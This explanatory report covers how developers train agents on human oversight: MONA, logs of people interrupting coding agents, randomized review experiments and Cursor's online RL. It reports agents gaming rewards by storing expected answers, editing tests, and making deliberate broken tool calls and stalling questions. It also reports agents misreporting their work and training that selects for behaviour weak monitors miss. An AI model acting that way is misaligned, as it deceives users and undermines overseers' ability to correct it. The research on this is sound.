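MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that fit in one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that stored the expected answers. All three of Wong and colleagues' loopholes need only one response, so MONA would have made no difference there. Developers can make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one accurately, but that means more steps to judge. The agent still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the overseer, and it may follow a multi-step plan it learned elsewhere.

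Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct. They recommended better monitoring first. But they compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because such training selects for behaviour the monitor can't detect. Wong and colleagues' results support this. They also note that some people have since blamed unchecked reward hacking for a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

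MONA has a further advantage when an overseer takes over from an agent, though its designers did not test it. Because MONA never credits earlier steps with later rewards, the agent's reasoning at step 3 isn't rewarded for a rescue at step 4, and the agent has no incentive at step 1 to steer towards or away from later interventions. However, someone has to judge all ten steps, including the nine at which nobody would have intervened.

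## People interrupting and correcting agents in use

People who use coding agents at work don't judge every step. They approve most of the agent's requests, skim some of the rest, and step in when something bothers them. Their reactions are attractive training data because they are plentiful and come from real tasks. But they also depend on how closely people were watching, which logs rarely show.

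### How often people step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and everything the agent does in response. Much more often, they objected after the agent had finished. In about 46% of their prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

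People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action separately, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste.

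The interruption rate is a poor measure of an agent's quality. It can rise because users have stopped checking each action, and *Physical AI* warns that a lower rate doesn't show improvement if failures increase.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take some other action, but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. People also seem to look hard at plans in Baumann and colleagues' logs, where the tool call that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. People pay less attention to single commands as a session goes on. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, people refused it about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so an approval late in a long session is weaker evidence than one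 at the start.

People also step in for reasons other than mistakes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working through 400 web tasks with an agent. Some interventions fixed errors or broke the agent out of a loop. Others expressed a preference the person hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, or helped the agent with a menu it couldn't operate. Because an earlier attempt had failed, a few people took over before anything had gone wrong. Some participants hardly ever intervened, some made short corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. If a developer labels every intervention as an error, unstated preferences are counted as the agent's mistakes, and the number of errors depends on who was watching.

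### Helpful corrections that look harmful

Suppose an overseer watches 200 attempts, of which 100 are going well and 100 badly. Help raises the success rate from 90% to 100% in the first group and from 20% to 40% in the second. The overseer steps in when an attempt looks bad, so they help 10 of the attempts going well and 80 of those going badly.

| Attempts that succeed | Going well | Going badly | All |
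|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer chooses: helped | 10 of 10 | 32 of 80 | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| Overseer chooses: not helped | 81 of 90 | 4 of 20 | 85 of 110 (77%) |
| Coin flip: helped | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Coin flip: not helped | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Help raised the odds of success in both groups, yet helped attempts in the log succeeded 30 percentage points less often than unhelped ones. If a coin flip had decided who got help, the log would have shown the true average benefit of 15 points.

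A developer could compare only attempts that were in equal trouble, but the log has to show how much trouble each was in, and the latest action isn't enough to show that. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and found that the learner's proposed actions were about equally good whether or not the person stepped in. People took over after a period when progress had stalled or reversed. A person may also react to something the log doesn't record, such as a memory of what happened last week.

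Another problem is that Baumann and colleagues' logging tool saves a session only if the user commits some code, so sessions that people abandon in frustration can be missing from the data. The average success rating for recorded sessions was 73.2 out of 100. If missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 breakdowns that users had objected to in the chat across 20,574 sessions. The most common kind, at 38%, was breaking an explicit instruction, and in 23% the agent misreported its own work. The count excludes problems that users fixed without comment or didn't notice. 9.33% of the breakdowns ended in a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. For the remaining breakdowns, the logs don't show whether the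 user fixed the problem, gave up or stopped caring.

Using a language model to label the logs introduces errors. Tang and colleagues' first pass produced 29,896 candidate breakdowns, and a second check removed almost half. One common error was that the model flagged behaviour as inappropriate even though the user had expressed no dissatisfaction.

### Flipping a coin at every step

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomize interventions within a trajectory. Whenever an agent reaches an eligible point, such as a proposed tool call, their system records the proposal and then intervenes with probability one half. The agent then continues, and the system randomizes again at the next eligible point, so one attempt can contain many small experiments.

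The simplest estimate of the effect at one kind of step is the success rate after an intervention minus the success rate without one. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by first predicting each attempt's outcome with a model trained on other attempts. Let m₁ be the predicted chance of success with an intervention, m₀ the prediction without one, and Y the actual outcome. Each decision then contributes

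```
intervention:      (m₁ − m₀) + 2·(Y − m₁)
no intervention:   (m₁ − m₀) − 2·(Y − m₀)
```

The factor of 2 is one divided by the probability of the assignment. Suppose the model predicts 70% with review and 50% without, but the true rates are 80% and 50%. The estimates average 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 for reviewed decisions and 0.2 for the others. The overall average is 0.3, the true effect, even though the model predicted 0.2. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the researchers know the coin's odds.

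In tests on two benchmarks, GPT-6 Luna reviewed tool calls proposed by two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. It could approve a call, replace it, or have the agent ask the user something. In τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service job, review helped GPT-5 nano both when it looked up information and when it changed records. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect on lookups was close to zero, though reviewing lookups of customer accounts did help.

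Results for narrow groups of calls can show where review helps most, but some apparent gains may be due to chance. On ToolSandbox, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the study covered 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review did nothing. Sawarni and colleagues recommend a separate trial before anyone relies on such a finding.

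The third experiment measured the effect of harmful interventions. A Qwen3.5 Flash agent had up to six tries at coding problems, some of which had contradictory tests. After a failed try, it received at random either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 after the fifth, although the two confidence intervals overlap. It raised the rate by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests were passing, but by only 0.3 when fewer than half were. An overseer with limited time might therefore watch most closely when an agent is nearly finished and has few tries left.

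### Testing a review policy that nobody ran

An overseer also needs to know whether a general rule, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, is worth following. Almost no attempt in the data will have followed that rule exactly by chance. Sawarni and colleagues instead adjust the outcome of every attempt:

```
value of a policy = average of [ Y + sum over decisions of (π − A)·b ]
```

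A is 1 if a review took place, π is 1 if the policy would have called for one, and b is the estimated effect of a review at that point, assuming the policy governs all later reviews. For example, say b is 0.10 for a cancellation and 0.03 for an address lookup, and an attempt failed after a reviewed lookup and an unreviewed cancellation. Under the policy of reviewing only cancellations, the adjusted outcome is 0 − 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.07, which removes the effect of the lookup review and adds the effect of the missing cancellation review. The average adjusted outcome over all attempts estimates the policy's success rate. Subtracting the same estimate for a policy of never reviewing gives the estimated gain.

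Random assignment alone no longer guarantees the right answer here, because b comes from a model that may have the wrong form. To check the adjusted estimates, the researchers ran nine such policies directly for GPT-5 nano on τ-bench Retail, with 456 attempts each. The direct tests and the adjusted estimates both showed gains for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the model's confidence interval for eight. The direct tests took 4,104 attempts in total, while the adjusted estimates all came from the same 2,280 randomised attempts, which can also be used to evaluate policies proposed later.

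All of these experiments used small agents and a model as the reviewer, so the particular effects may not carry over to people supervising stronger agents. The coin flip also leaves half of the eligible steps unreviewed. In real work, an overseer could exclude irreversible commands from the experiment and always review them, but would then learn nothing about the benefit of those reviews. The experiments also measure success on the current attempt, not what an agent would learn from the correction.

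Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, assigns a model at random to each live user session and records whether the agent succeeds in carrying out the user's corrections. Randomising whole sessions lets Arena compare how well models carry out corrections, but it doesn't show whether a correction at a given step was worth making.

### Edits, pairs and rewards

Once a developer has decided which corrections to trust, there are three common ways to train on them. The annotation tool Potato supports two, which its guide *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* describes. An annotator sees each of the agent's steps beside an editable copy, fixes what is wrong, and can give a reason. Potato then exports

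- the task with the corrected trajectory, for supervised training
- the task with both versions, marking the corrected one as chosen and the original as rejected

The second format suits direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen text over the rejected text more than it did before. The two formats treat unedited steps differently. Supervised training on the corrected trajectory reinforces all of them, including mistakes the annotator overlooked. In a preference pair, the steps before the first edit are the same in both versions, so they cancel out. Training then acts on the edit and the steps after it, and those later steps may no longer fit the edited history.

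For the ten-step example, a narrower pair would be safer. The prompt would be the history up to step 4, with the overseer's edit as the chosen action and the attempted overwrite as the rejected one. The agent would then learn what to avoid as well as what to do, and the later steps couldn't interfere.

Potato leaves unedited trajectories out of both exports because an unchanged trajectory adds nothing to train on. This avoids treating a lack of edits as approval, but it also discards attempts that someone read carefully and found to be good. The resulting training set is made up of attempts that went wrong.

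The third way is to turn people's reactions into a reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

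```
0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

so the model does best by suggesting something only when p is above 25%. To keep the data on-policy, Cursor released each new version and collected reactions to it within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly dropped the ones they didn't want.

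This kind of reward has to score cases where the user doesn't respond. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a similar system records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer looks away to answer a question, the system can record a rejection of a suggestion the programmer never read. At a permission prompt, inattention tends to cause the opposite error, because the distracted user clicks to approve.

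### What Cursor's agent learned from its users

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

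Cursor also reports two side effects. At first, it discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

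Both problems come from an option that earns 0 when trying would probably earn less. The same option in Tab's reward works as intended, because an editor should suggest nothing when it has no good suggestion. But an agent asked to fix a bug shouldn't be able to avoid a bad score by failing to start.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who have work to finish and will object. That holds only for faults the users notice. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 65.0% of the agent's code survived into commits when the agent wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 55.9% when people wrote some of it. Yet an automatic scanner found that agent-written commits introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Rewarding code for staying in the codebase could favour code that nobody has read closely.

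### What the log has to keep

Much of this ambiguity arises because ordinary logs record what happened but not how it came about. For the ten-step example, a log fit for training would contain something like this:

| Record | Example entry | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Author of each step | Overseer at step 4, agent elsewhere | Choosing what to imitate, mask or reward |
| Proposed and executed action | Overwrite proposed, edit executed | Supplying the rejected half of a pair |
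| Reason | The command changed the tests instead of fixing the bug | Separating errors from preferences |
| What the overseer could see | The same files as the agent, and no hidden tests | Finding corrections the agent couldn't have worked out |
| Rule for stepping in | A person read every command that changed a file | Interpreting the steps with no intervention |
| Outcome | Passed with help | Keeping the rescue out of the agent's own success rate |

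Some existing systems keep parts of this. Guo and colleagues recorded whether the person or the agent took each action, along with the time and a snapshot of the page. *Physical AI* recommends storing what triggered each takeover, and counting a task as assisted even if the robot finished it alone after the person gave back control. Potato can require a reason for each edit, but the setting is off by default.

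The rule for when to intervene is easy to forget because it applies mostly to steps where nobody intervened. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which concerns cars that prompt their drivers, recommends recording the policy behind every decision to intervene or stay silent. Otherwise, prompts may look useful only because the system issued them in easier situations. When the overseer is a person, the record should at least distinguish steps that someone read and accepted from steps that nobody opened.

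An overseer may see different kinds of information within one experiment. In τ-bench Retail, Sawarni and colleagues' reviewer saw the store's rules, the tool descriptions and the conversation, but could not search the customer database. In some versions of ToolSandbox, the researchers scrambled the tool names or documentation that the agent saw but gave the reviewer the relevant rules. A corrected call from those versions may therefore rely on information the agent didn't have, so the log should record what the reviewer could see that the agent could not.
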